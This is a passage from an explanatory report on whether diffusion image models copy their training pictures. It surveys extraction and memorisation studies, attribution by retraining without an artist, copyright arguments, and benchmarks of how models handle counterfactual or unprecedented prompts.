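At first the networks' outputs became more alike, as in the experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues. Then, while the networks were still improving on faces they had never processed, their outputs began to diverge as each network moved towards its own training faces. Developers usually stop training when that improvement ends, and by then some outputs had features that closely resembled those of the nearest training face. The usual test for copies, the one-third rule that Bonnaire and colleagues used, flagged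 fewer than one in a thousand outputs.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain that a model can learn broad structure, such as where the eyes go, from any large sample of faces, whereas fine detail depends more on the faces available. They studied small sets of tiny greyscale pictures, but Kaiser and Kollmann report a related effect in much larger published models. These models remove noise from their training pictures more accurately than from unseen ones, and the gap grows with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets. During generation, the models' estimates also moved closer to the training pictures than to comparable unseen ones, but did not become less similar to the unseen ones.

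A picture that is not a copy of another may still not be independent of it. Many infringement disputes concern a picture that takes some distinctive features of another without repeating the whole. A program that looks only for near-duplicates would not flag such a picture, but a jury might still find that it infringes.

### What kind of novelty is this?

The faces generated from 100,000 photographs were not in the data. Margaret Boden also distinguished between combining familiar elements, exploring the possibilities of an existing style, and changing the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The black and white bands are combinations. A face that belongs to no one but fits easily among photographs of celebrities looks more like exploration.

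These experiments could not easily have detected Boden's third kind of creativity, because a wholly new type of picture would not have belonged with the training data and so would have counted as a failure. The half-black, half-white picture would also count as an error if the aim were to make plain black or plain white ones. Kamb and Ganguli's theory explains new faces and three-armed tops by the same mechanism, and people call one creative and the other a mistake after looking at the result. Finding out whether models can do more when a prompt asks for something without precedent would take a different sort of test.

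### Collage or learning?

The mosaic theory helps plaintiffs describe an output as pieces of real people's pictures. Neogi and Iqbal, physicists with no stake in the lawsuits, describe the mechanism as producing "a kind of mosaic of training data" in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (2026). The learned-structure account helps defendants because it supports Midjourney's comparison of its model to a person who learns to draw.

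Plaintiffs would have trouble proving infringement from a mosaic of small patches. No one owns a patch of dark blue five pixels wide, just as no one owns a single word. The same patch of evening sky probably appears in thousands of photographs, so it would be hard to tell whose photograph it came from. Kamb and Ganguli's formula also needs all the training pictures, while a trained network produces similar outputs without them. The formula's success in predicting the outputs doesn't prove that the network stores the patches.

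However, the patches are larger early in generation, when the layout takes shape. If an output takes the keeper's pose, heavy sky and lamplight from the lighthouse photograph, the photographer may well have a claim, even if the coat's texture came from elsewhere. A court would compare the two pictures in the usual way, and the mosaic theory would at most help show where the likeness came from.

Much of the structure that models learn is not protected by copyright, but some of it can be someone's protected expression. Suppose a researcher collects 200,000 different pictures of Spider-Man, divides them into two sets and trains a network on each. The experiment with faces suggests that, given the same noise, the two networks would probably produce almost the same picture of Spider-Man, in a pose found in neither set. The networks would pass the best available test of generalisation, but the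 picture would still show Disney's character.

The theories bear more directly on disputes about the developer. They suggest that the size of the collection, the length of training and the design of the network all affect how closely outputs follow particular pictures, and the developer controls all three. A plaintiff could ask what the developer did to reduce copying, and a developer that had stopped training early and tested outputs for resemblance to the training pictures would have a better answer than one that hadn't.

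A large training collection may protect an obscure artist from copying less than its size suggests. Kaiser and Kollmann point out that, in their simplified model, narrowing a request has the same effect as shrinking the training data to the pictures that match it. Thousands of photographs may match "old lighthouse keeper at dusk", but perhaps only a dozen pages match a heron in a cracked monocle and a patched yellow raincoat. A real model would still draw on everything else it had learned about birds and coats. But in the experiments with faces, networks trained on only ten or a hundred pictures produced near-copies.

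## How often do models copy, and can a new picture be traced to its sources?

The experiments on faces show that a network copies when it has few pictures to learn from or trains on them for too long, but not how often a large model copies when people type ordinary prompts. Two teams measured this on Stable Diffusion, which was convenient to test because anyone could download it and look up the pictures it had learned from.

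### Counting copies in Stable Diffusion

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, looked for partial as well as complete copies. They counted an output as replicating a training picture if both contained an identical object, in the foreground or background, apart from minor changes. They used 9,000 randomly chosen captions from the training data as prompts, and a program scored each output's similarity to 12 million training pictures. About 170 outputs (1.88 per cent) scored above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, and the team saw a good deal of copying among them. One of these outputs matched a training picture in everything except the painting on the wall.

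This rate could be too low, because those 12 million pictures were less than 0.6 per cent of the training data. Stable Diffusion could reproduce Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, for example, which was in a part of the collection that the team didn't search. The rate could also be too high for ordinary use, because captions from the training data sometimes contain phrases that the model associates with one picture. However, none of the copies matched the picture whose caption had prompted it.

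Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked only for near-copies of whole pictures. They picked the 350,000 pictures with the most duplicates in the training data and generated 500 outputs from each one's caption, for a total of 175 million. A model that makes a new picture each time should give 500 different results, so they treated ten or more nearly identical outputs as a sign of copying. They compared these candidates with the training pictures and found 94 matches within a strict limit on pixel differences. Inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye raised the total to 109.

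One of these was a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, which the model returned when prompted with only her name. The output differed from the original by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on the same scale.

The team therefore recovered 0.03 per cent of the pictures they tried, which they had chosen because they seemed most likely to work. Dividing 109 by 175 million, which gives less than one in a million, understates how often the model copied, because each of the 109 pictures should have appeared at least ten times. The method would also miss a picture that the model copies once in 500 tries.

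Nasr and colleagues ran the same test on Imagen, a private Google model. They also tried the pictures least like anything else in the training data.

| Model | Training pictures tried | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 (0.03%) |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 (2.3%) |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 (0.6%) |

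Imagen had more than twice as many parameters as Stable Diffusion and had trained for longer on a smaller collection of images. The three unusual pictures it reproduced each appeared only once in its training data, so removing duplicates wouldn't have protected them.

These counts leave out much that matters to a court. When the team asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was plainly Obama, but it didn't count because no training picture was close to it. By the same rule, a new picture of Yoda wouldn't count.

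The counts are more useful in the dispute over whether a model is itself a copy of its training pictures. On this evidence, Stable Diffusion may contain copies of at least 109 pictures, but probably not of most of the others that the team tried. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) doubt that it contains copies even of the 109. They argue that an extraction depends on what the person doing it already knows, and that reconstructing a picture with effort is different from finding it stored. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy. The objection fits Getty's case well, because Getty got its watermark out of Stable Diffusion by imitating the exact structure of its own captions. It fits the picture of Ann Graham Lotz much less well, because anyone could type her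 name, and her name doesn't describe her pose or the lighting.

### What makes copying likelier

Duplicates in the training data greatly raise the risk of copying. In Somepalli and colleagues' study, the training pictures that Stable Diffusion matched most closely appeared about 34 times on average in the part of the data they searched, compared with about 12 times for a random picture. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates, though that is partly because they searched among duplicates. The risk arises because some pictures have far more duplicates than others. Somepalli and colleagues point out that if every picture appeared 1,000 times, the model would learn the same thing as if each appeared once, given the same amount of training.

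Distinctive captions matter too. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt reproduced one particular sofa about 20 per cent of the time, presumably because sellers had used the same room to advertise many prints. Sag (2023), in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, tried to provoke copying. The caption of a stock photograph of orange macarons produced nothing close to the photograph, and neither Stable Diffusion nor Midjourney came near a Dalí painting. But Midjourney drew Banksy's stencil of a girl reaching for a heart-shaped balloon, even when Sag described the picture without naming Banksy. The image is simple, and the training data has many versions of it with similar labels. Sag made only a handful of pictures for each test, so his results illustrate the pattern but can't show how often copying happens.

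Copying is most likely when the training set is small. As in the other experiments with faces, Somepalli and colleagues found that copying faded as the training set grew, in their case from 300 pictures to 30,000. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) could predict the model size at which copying would take over, at least for artificial data. People who train a small add-on model on a few dozen pictures of one character, like the Ultraman fans in Hangzhou, may run the highest risk of copying.

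### Measurements since 2025

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a collection with duplicates removed. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes exact copying as much rarer in models trained this way. It tests Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for template copying, in which an output repeats a training picture's layout and changes some of the details.

Cleaning up the data for a new model does not change the old ones, which people still use and adapt. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) reports a strict test of 61 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorised. The researchers used 300 unrelated captions to measure how much likeness arises without memorisation, and counted a picture as copied only if its likeness clearly exceeded that level. Version 1.4 had copied 36 of the 61 and version 1.5 had copied 35. A looser test would have given 47 and 49. Realistic Vision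 5.1, which was made by training Stable Diffusion on more pictures, had copied 30, of which 29 were among the original 36. So a developer can release a model that copies a photograph the developer never handled.

Some newer image models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, instead of removing noise. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports recovering near-identical copies of 698 training pictures from one such model, which has 2.1 billion parameters. But the researchers gave the model the first part of each picture, which helps far more than a caption would.

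Results also depend on the counting rule. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) treats a prompt as memorised if at least one of 20 outputs scores above 0.7 for similarity to the original. Under this rule, a prompt with a 5 per cent chance of producing a copy on each try has about a 64 per cent chance of counting as memorised.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found no credible copies among 2,500 outputs from each of two models. But the researchers compared these outputs with 2,500 human artworks, not the models' training data, so they would have missed a copy of almost any other picture.

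There seems to be no published copying rate for the commercial models most people use in 2026. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measures how often several of them, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Nano Banana, refuse requests for protected characters, logos and celebrities. Refusal rates varied widely with the model, the subject and the wording of the prompt. They show how well a filter works, but a model that refuses to draw Yoda may still be able to. Outside researchers can't measure copying properly without the training data, though the film studios' experts could do so once Midjourney hands over its collection.

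### Why typical pictures come back first

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found that when a collection has no duplicates, models tend to memorise typical pictures before odd ones. One might expect the reverse, since general patterns don't help a model with odd pictures.

The study began with artificial data, strings of 16 symbols built from layers of rules, much as a picture consists of objects and objects consist of parts. Some rules came up more often than others. The model learned from 20,000 different strings out of the roughly 6.4 billion that the rules allowed, so a generated string was very unlikely to match a training string by chance. The model first learned to make new strings that obeyed the rules. Later it began to reproduce training strings, starting with those made of common parts.

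The team then trained a model on 10,000 celebrity faces and used 40 labels, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick", to estimate how typical each face was. The model again reproduced typical faces earlier in training than less typical ones.

In both experiments, just before the model began copying, its outputs contained too many common features and too few rare ones. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call this output "slop", a popular insult for bland machine-made work. Developers can usually avoid it by stopping training as soon as the model gets worse on data it hasn't learned from, but the margin is narrow, and smaller models produce slop for longer during training.

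This may partly explain why generated pictures often look generic. If someone asked a model in this state for a lighthouse keeper, it would show him with a white beard and a pipe even more often than photographers do. But the team used small models, and commercial developers also adjust their models towards pictures that people rate highly, which could make the pictures bland on its own.

The result may be compatible with Imagen's three unusual pictures, despite the apparent conflict, because Nasr and colleagues used each picture's own caption as the prompt, and few other pictures would have matched it.

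Copyright gives typical pictures less protection. Haviv and colleagues explain that a work with little protected expression, such as a standard product photograph, gets "thin" protection, which covers only exact or nearly exact copying. A richly expressive work gets "thick" protection, which extends to looser imitations. The owner of a conventional photograph may be able to sue over a near-copy, but not over other pictures that share only its common features.

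### Removing one artist from a model

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied the reverse problem of tracing an output back to the training pictures behind it. They call an output attributable to a picture if the model would have made something different from the same prompt and starting noise if it had been trained without that picture. The definition also applies to all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist.

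The direct way to check whether an artist's work influenced a picture is to retrain the model without that artist. One of Dai and Gifford's collections had 744 artists, so checking them all this way would have meant training 744 more models. They instead built each generator out of many separate diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the collection. At every step of generation, the models estimate the noise separately and the software averages their estimates. To remove an artist, Dai and Gifford switch off every model trained on that artist's work, then generate again from the same noise. The remaining models never processed the work, so it cannot influence the new picture.

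The difficulty is removing one artist without losing the others. Suppose there are four models and six artists, and each artist's work goes to a different pair of models. To remove the artist whose work went to models 1 and 2, one switches off those two and averages models 3 and 4. Every other artist still has at least one model left, because no two artists share a pair. The number of artists a generator can handle grows very quickly with the number of models. Dai and Gifford's *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the work, describes generators made of 22 or 24 models, and 22 models are enough to give each of about 705,000 artists a different set of eleven.

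Dai and Gifford trained 24 generators on seven public collections, which included handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity faces and paintings. The training sets ranged from 256 to 162,770 pictures. They made between 25 and 100 outputs with each generator, removed each picture, person or artist in turn, and recorded the largest change any single removal caused.

That change shrank as the training collections grew. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. After Dai and Gifford removed Campin's work, the generator made a clearly different picture. A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture that most resembled *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. After they removed Jones's work, it made almost the same picture.

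The training picture that an output most resembles may therefore have had little influence on it. To find out how often this happens, Dai and Gifford removed the closest match from the training collection and checked whether the output produced without it still resembled it more than any other picture in the collection. If so, the removed picture couldn't have caused the likeness. After correcting for matches that change for unrelated reasons, they found that false attributions became more common as collections grew.

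In 14 of 3,731 cases, every pixel of the output stayed the same after every removal. All 14 were black-and-white digits from a generator trained on 59,984 digits, which Dai and Gifford had sorted at random into 190 groups. In pictures with continuous shades, tiny fluctuations make an exact match practically impossible, so the share of outputs counted as unchanged depends on how much change one is willing to ignore.

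The effect does not seem to shrink only because one picture is a smaller share of a larger collection. When Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 groups and removed a whole group each time, whatever the size of the collection, the effect still shrank. They also trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits, omitting one digit at a time, and saw the same decline, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of their unusual generators.

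They conclude that tracing an output to one picture, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial diffusion models. That goes beyond what they could test. Their method works only on generators designed for it, so nobody can use it on Midjourney, and their largest collection was thousands of times smaller than Stable Diffusion's. They accept that even a model trained on a billion pictures sometimes returns a near-copy, which would be traceable. They also suspect that removing duplicates could make outputs easier to trace, because a picture is dispensable when others in the collection repeat its features. They tested text prompts only on celebrity faces, so they didn't measure how a model responds to a prompt naming an artist whose work it never learned from, which is probably what illustrators care about most.

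The training data as a whole could still have mattered despite these results. When a candidate wins an election by 10,000 votes, the voters together decide the outcome even though no single voter does.

### Is the output "based upon" anything?

A derivative work must be "based upon" one or more earlier works. If a model would have made almost the same picture with any one of its training pictures removed, a developer can argue that the output isn't based upon any of them. A plaintiff normally also has to establish access, meaning that the copier had an opportunity to see the work. Dai and Gifford write that if an output didn't need a particular work, that seems to refute access to it.

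This is doubtful as law. A plaintiff usually proves copying by showing access and similarity, and a training record that lists the picture is about the strongest evidence of access there is. A court doesn't ask whether the defendant could have made the same thing without the picture. Suppose a student copies a paragraph that appears in two library books. If either book had been missing, the student would have copied the paragraph from the other, but that doesn't mean the student copied from neither.

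Reposting online creates the same situation. If 40 websites reposted the lighthouse photograph, removing one copy from the training data leaves 39, and the output may not change. A useful test for a court would remove every copy and close adaptation of the photograph together. Dai and Gifford's method allows this because the pictures can be grouped in any way, but somebody would first have to find all the versions.

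A model may learn a famous character such as Spider-Man from thousands of pictures, and it will still draw him if any one of them is missing. By Dai and Gifford's test, the output would not be attributable to any of those pictures, but it would plainly show Disney's character. Sag notes that a plaintiff who relies on a character doesn't have to identify which work the defendant's picture resembles. If every picture of Spider-Man were removed from the training data, including fan drawings, the model could no longer draw him from his name alone, so the output does depend on the character.

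Dai and Gifford suggest that a developer could keep generating pictures until it gets one that would not noticeably change if any single training image were removed. Such a filter might reduce near-copies of individual photographs, but it would still allow pictures of Spider-Man, because many training images show him. Haviv and colleagues similarly consider memorisation neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. A memorised picture, for example, may contain nothing that anyone owns.

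Retraining a model without a picture could still give a developer good evidence in some cases. Suppose a photographer sues over a generated sunset that closely resembles hers, and a model trained without any version of her photograph makes the same sunset. The likeness then probably came from the thousands of other sunsets in the collection, and the photographer would have trouble proving that the output copied hers. The result would help the developer less on fair use, because the photographer could argue, as the music publishers did against Anthropic, that a company can't justify copying a work it didn't need.

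The test might help the illustrator of the heron more than Disney. If the cracked monocle and the patched raincoat appear in only one book, a model trained without that book would probably draw a different heron. That would be strong evidence that the features came from the illustrator. But only the developer has the data and computers to run the test.

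## Do image models fail when a prompt has no precedent?

The experiments on tracing outputs used ordinary subjects such as faces, digits and paintings. People who think that image models can only rework old pictures also predict that a model will fail when a user asks for a kind of picture that nobody has made. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An image model learns the regularities of its training data, for example that people sit on horses and not the other way round.
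2. An unprecedented prompt breaks some of those regularities.
3. When a prompt conflicts with a regularity, the model follows the regularity.
4. So the user who types an unprecedented prompt gets a familiar picture back.

Most of the dispute is about whether models follow the regularity, which researchers can test. But it isn't obvious that an unprecedented prompt must disrupt a model much. A heron conducting an orchestra of teapots is presumably new, yet every teapot can look ordinary. If a model works from small patches, as the mosaic theory holds, a patch of glaze looks the same as it would in an ordinary scene.

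So it matters what is new about the prompt. The heron is a new combination of things models have often drawn separately. A counterfactual prompt asks for a scene that contradicts how the world normally works, such as a river running uphill. A prompt could also ask for a new style or genre, as if someone in 1850 had asked for a Cubist portrait without having the word for it.

### A horse on an astronaut

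In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, and its picture of an astronaut riding a horse became famous. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and got ten pictures for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one entirely correct picture, but none produced ten.

A month later Google announced Imagen, claiming a "deep level of language understanding". Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well, but all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut failed. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus compared this with the newspaper joke that "man bites dog" is news because it is rare. Other researchers suggested that the training data was at fault, or that the model had enough common sense to reject the idea.

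Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, reworded the prompt to ask for a horse riding "on shoulders of" an astronaut, and nearly every output was right. Marcus concluded that the model could draw the scene but didn't connect the original sentence to it. This was a good criticism of Google's claim, but the result also weakens the argument from precedent, because the scene was just as unprecedented after the rewording as before.

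The weakness lasted for years in models that anyone could download. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of difficulty, with people judging the results. The models succeeded on 0 to 7 per cent of prompts that reversed a normal relation and 12 to 44 per cent of those that described surreal scenes. But all five also scored zero on prompts that specified how many of each object to draw, even though a request for six stones, for example, is ordinary. A failure on a strange prompt is therefore weak evidence that the strangeness caused it, unless the same model succeeds on a comparable ordinary prompt.

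In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that models would handle odd combinations within three years. They agreed on five prompts, including one for stained glass showing a raven with a key in its mouth, perched on a woman's shoulder in a library. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one picture in ten was right in every detail. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the best model of June 2022 got none. Outside graders credited models with one that September and two in January 2024. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, got all five on the first try.

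In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that the problem was solved. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times, giving the person two arms and the bear two heads. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

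In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated 17 prompts that he had given ChatGPT eight months earlier, allowing three tries each time and describing the mistake after each failure. The earlier version had failed on 11. GPT-4o failed on four of those, and its wrong images were mostly closer to what he had asked for. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. It still put ordinary wings on an aeroplane that should have had only eagle's wings, and it broke the chain when it took the wheels off a bicycle. Davis also added an ordinary prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and GPT-4o failed on that too.

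In June 2025, Google's Imagen 4 still failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut in all four tries reported in Marcus's *Image generation*. By April 2026, Willison (2026) had posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. One picture doesn't show how often a model succeeds, and after four years of argument a horse riding an astronaut is hardly unprecedented, though the whole stack probably was.

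### Ten past ten

Some of the best evidence for the argument from precedent comes from ordinary prompts. For years, people who asked for a glass of wine full to the brim got one about half full. Liverpool Hope's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?* attributes this to the training pictures, since photographers usually show wine as waiters pour it. On OpenAI's user forum, one contributor to *Why Can’t ChatGPT* reports that the problem went away with the company's next image model. Another had defended the old model for pouring "like a sommelier". That is a fair defence, and the prompt's wording is part of the problem, because restaurants don't fill a "full glass" of wine to the brim. A user of Google's newer Nano Banana 2 reports in *Follow Up* that a request for a full glass left a gap below the rim, so the next prompt had to rule out any space at all.

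Advertisers nearly always set watches to 10:10, and image models tend to draw clocks at that time too. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks stood at 10:10 in 67 per cent of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave these times in digits, the 20 most current models got all three clocks right in only a third of the pictures. Adding a description and a drawing of a dial with the hands in the right place raised that share to three quarters.

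*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) tested image models by requesting clocks set to different times and counting the times the images showed. The most common readable time was 10:10 for all four models in its table, appearing on 48 per cent of the clocks from FLUX.2 and 47 per cent of those from Nano Banana.

Image models' failures seem to depend less on how novel a request is than on whether a very common picture competes with it. Many current models fail to draw a clock at 2:35, which is an ordinary request, yet one model from the same year could draw a horse balanced on an astronaut on a pelican. Clocks are usually pictured at 10:10, and the horse also had a competing picture, because images of people riding horses are very common. A heron conducting teapots has no obvious competing picture, so the model has nothing in particular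 to fall back on.

This also affects copyright, because someone may own the familiar picture. Nobody owns the convention of setting a dial to 10:10, but when prompted for "animated toys," Midjourney produced the cast of *Toy Story*. If the illustrator's heron leans left on every page of the book, a user who asks for it to lean right could easily get the illustrator's left-leaning heron anyway.

### Worlds with different laws

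*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, June 2026) presents CF-World, the most thorough test of counterfactual prompts. The title comes from Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that has always been fed when the farmer appears, and so expects food on the day it is killed for Thanksgiving.

CF-World has 3,276 prompts, three for each of 1,092 scenarios based on middle-school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. The first prompt describes a scene under the real laws. The second changes a law and states the visible result. The third changes the same law but leaves the model to infer the result. For example, the three prompts might describe an apple dropping from a branch to the grass, an apple falling up into the sky because gravity pulls upwards, and an apple coming loose from a branch in a world where gravity pulls upwards.

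Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios. Five of the researchers reviewed them and kept those that at least two reviewers approved. This removed nearly two thirds, mostly because the expected picture was ambiguous or the reasoning didn't hold up.

A program that can interpret images scores each picture by answering questions about it, giving each answer a value between 0 and 1. Questions about technical quality have a total weight of 1 to 3, a question about whether the main subject obeys the stated law has a weight of 12 to 16, and questions about whether the surroundings fit have a total weight of 7 to 9. With weights of 2, 14 and 8, a sharp picture that completely ignores the changed law gets 2 points out of 24, or 0.08. If the picture of the ordinary scene scores below 0.5, both counterfactual scores for that scenario become zero, so a model gets no credit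 for counterfactual pictures if it can't draw the ordinary scene.

Lei and colleagues tested 14 models and scored everything twice, with the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and with Gemini 3 Pro. These are the results for ten of the models, with the Qwen score first and the Gemini score second:

| Model | Real law | Changed law, result stated | Changed law, result left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.11 |
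| SANA 1.5 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.17 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Nano Banana | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
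| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

Every model did worse when the law changed, and worse again when it had to infer the result. The drop was much smaller for the last four, the closed commercial models. SANA 1.5's Qwen score fell by more than half when the law changed, while Nano Banana Pro's fell by less than a third.

The middle column matters most for the argument from precedent because its prompts describe the picture explicitly. A low score in the last column may only mean that the model didn't work out what would happen.

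Some of the fall comes from the scoring. Setting scores to zero when the ordinary picture fails lowers weak models' scores more than strong models'. The scoring programs' instructions also changed between levels. Lei and colleagues told Qwen to be "balanced" about ordinary scenes but to look for flaws in counterfactual ones and score them harshly, because it had been giving high marks to pictures that showed the ordinary world instead. That could exaggerate the difference. However, they told Gemini to overlook minor blemishes in the counterfactual pictures, and its scores showed much the same pattern.

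Two people also scored 1,000 of the pictures without knowing which model had made them. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their scores agreed with each other at 0.85, while Qwen's scores agreed with their average at 0.76 and Gemini's at 0.71. Gemini's agreement dropped to 0.58 on the prompts that change a law and state the result. Both programs' scores ranked the closed models above the open ones, so that result is reliable, but small differences between individual models don't mean much.

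### What the models find hard

Lei and colleagues then tried to separate the possible causes, using the ten open models. To test whether the models could follow a rule at all, they wrote 198 prompts about simple symbolic scenes, covering 33 rules. Some prompts stated the real rule and others a changed one, such as gravity pulling left. FLUX.2 scored 0.53 with real rules and 0.52 with changed ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both. Janus-Pro fell from 0.19 to 0.07, but most models' scores dropped fairly little. The models followed even the real rules poorly, which one would not expect if unfamiliarity were the main problem.

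The researchers also tested 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, and compared each with a common pair. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. The drop is real but small, which suggests that models that did badly on changed laws could still mostly handle new combinations.

Lei and colleagues also rewrote the counterfactual prompts to describe the key objects or attributes instead of naming them, such as "a round red fruit with a short stalk" instead of "an apple". If a model has tied the word "apple" to apples on trees and in bowls, avoiding the word should help. It helped all ten models, but not by much. FLUX.2 gained the most, from 0.42 to 0.51, and Show-o2 went from 0.31 to 0.37, while Janus-Pro gained only 0.01. They conclude that the familiar associations of words interfere, but that the main difficulty is reasoning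 about rules.

CF-World supports part of the argument, because it shows that models often draw the ordinary world when a prompt describes a different one. But a bias toward familiar scenes is only one of at least two causes of their failures.

### Rare things, from the same model

If image models favor the familiar, they should do better with things that appeared often in training. In 2024 Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues compared 34 models, including image generators, with their training data. They found that performance on a concept improved by roughly the same amount each time its frequency was multiplied by the same factor. For example, if a model drew an animal correctly 30 per cent of the time after 100 pictures and 40 per cent after 1,000, it would need 10,000 to reach 50 per cent.

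That trend is a good reason to expect poor drawings of obscure animals, but it doesn't settle what happens with unprecedented prompts. It gives no meaningful prediction for zero examples, and no training pictures show a heron conducting teapots. Models often succeed with such prompts, presumably because herons and teapots are each common enough in the training data.

*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each word in a prompt influenced each part of the picture. With "a brownish octopus", the adjective's influence stayed on the animal throughout. With a rare attribute, as in "a hairy octopus", it spread out and faded in the middle and later steps of generation, and the model produced an ordinary octopus.

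Their remedy, published in July 2026, needs no further training. At each step the software makes one estimate for "a hairy octopus" and another for "an octopus", and subtracts. What remains is roughly the contribution of "hairy", which the software multiplies and adds back:

final estimate = usual estimate + s × (estimate for "a hairy octopus" − estimate for "an octopus")

If the two estimates for a spot in the picture are 0.30 and 0.28, the word "hairy" accounts for the 0.02 difference. The software multiplies that difference by s, so with s set to 5, the value that worked best on average, it adds 0.10. With s set to 9, the octopus becomes a blur. To keep its shape, the software also generates an ordinary octopus and uses its outline as a guide for most of the steps, so even this method relies on a familiar picture.

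Jiang and colleagues tested the method on RareBench, which has 40 prompts in each of eight categories, including odd textures, odd actions and odd relations between objects. A language model graded how well each image showed the unusual feature. Averaged over the categories, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored about 79 out of 100 on its own and about 88 with the method. The method added 14.5 points on odd actions, such as a smiling rose, but only 2.5 on relations between objects, as in the well-known horse and astronaut prompt.

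An earlier method, Rare-to-Frequent, uses a language model to find a common thing with the same attribute as the rare one. For "a bearded apple" it might choose "a bearded person" and use that prompt to guide part of the process. Jiang and colleagues say this brings out the beard but tends to distort the apple, because people have many features besides beards. In their tests it raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's average score only from about 74 to 75, and lowered its scores on odd shapes and on relations. However, they were testing a competitor to their own method, and Rare-to-Frequent's inventors might have got better results with it.

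In both cases the same trained model, with the same settings, produced pictures it had failed to produce before. So, as with Neyshabur's rewording, a failure on an odd prompt often shows what a model does by default rather than the limit of what it can draw.

### Steering towards the unlikely

In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (January 2026), Song and Elgammal tried to generate new pictures without an odd prompt. They argue that image models lack creativity because developers and the usual quality scores both reward typical results. They define a picture's novelty as −log P, where P is the probability that the model produces something like it. With base-10 logarithms, a one-in-ten picture scores 1 and a one-in-a-thousand picture scores 3.

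To estimate these probabilities for vehicles, for example, they had a model called Kandinsky 2.1 produce 5,000 lists of numbers, each describing the content of a picture of a vehicle. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to these lists, then adjusted part of the model step by step so that its new vehicles moved towards the edges of that distribution.

A picture of random smudges would also be very improbable, so the method needs limits on the model. One limit penalises summaries that drift too far from the word "vehicle". Another uses a second AI model to check every 25 steps whether a picture still shows a vehicle, and ends the run if the answer is no.

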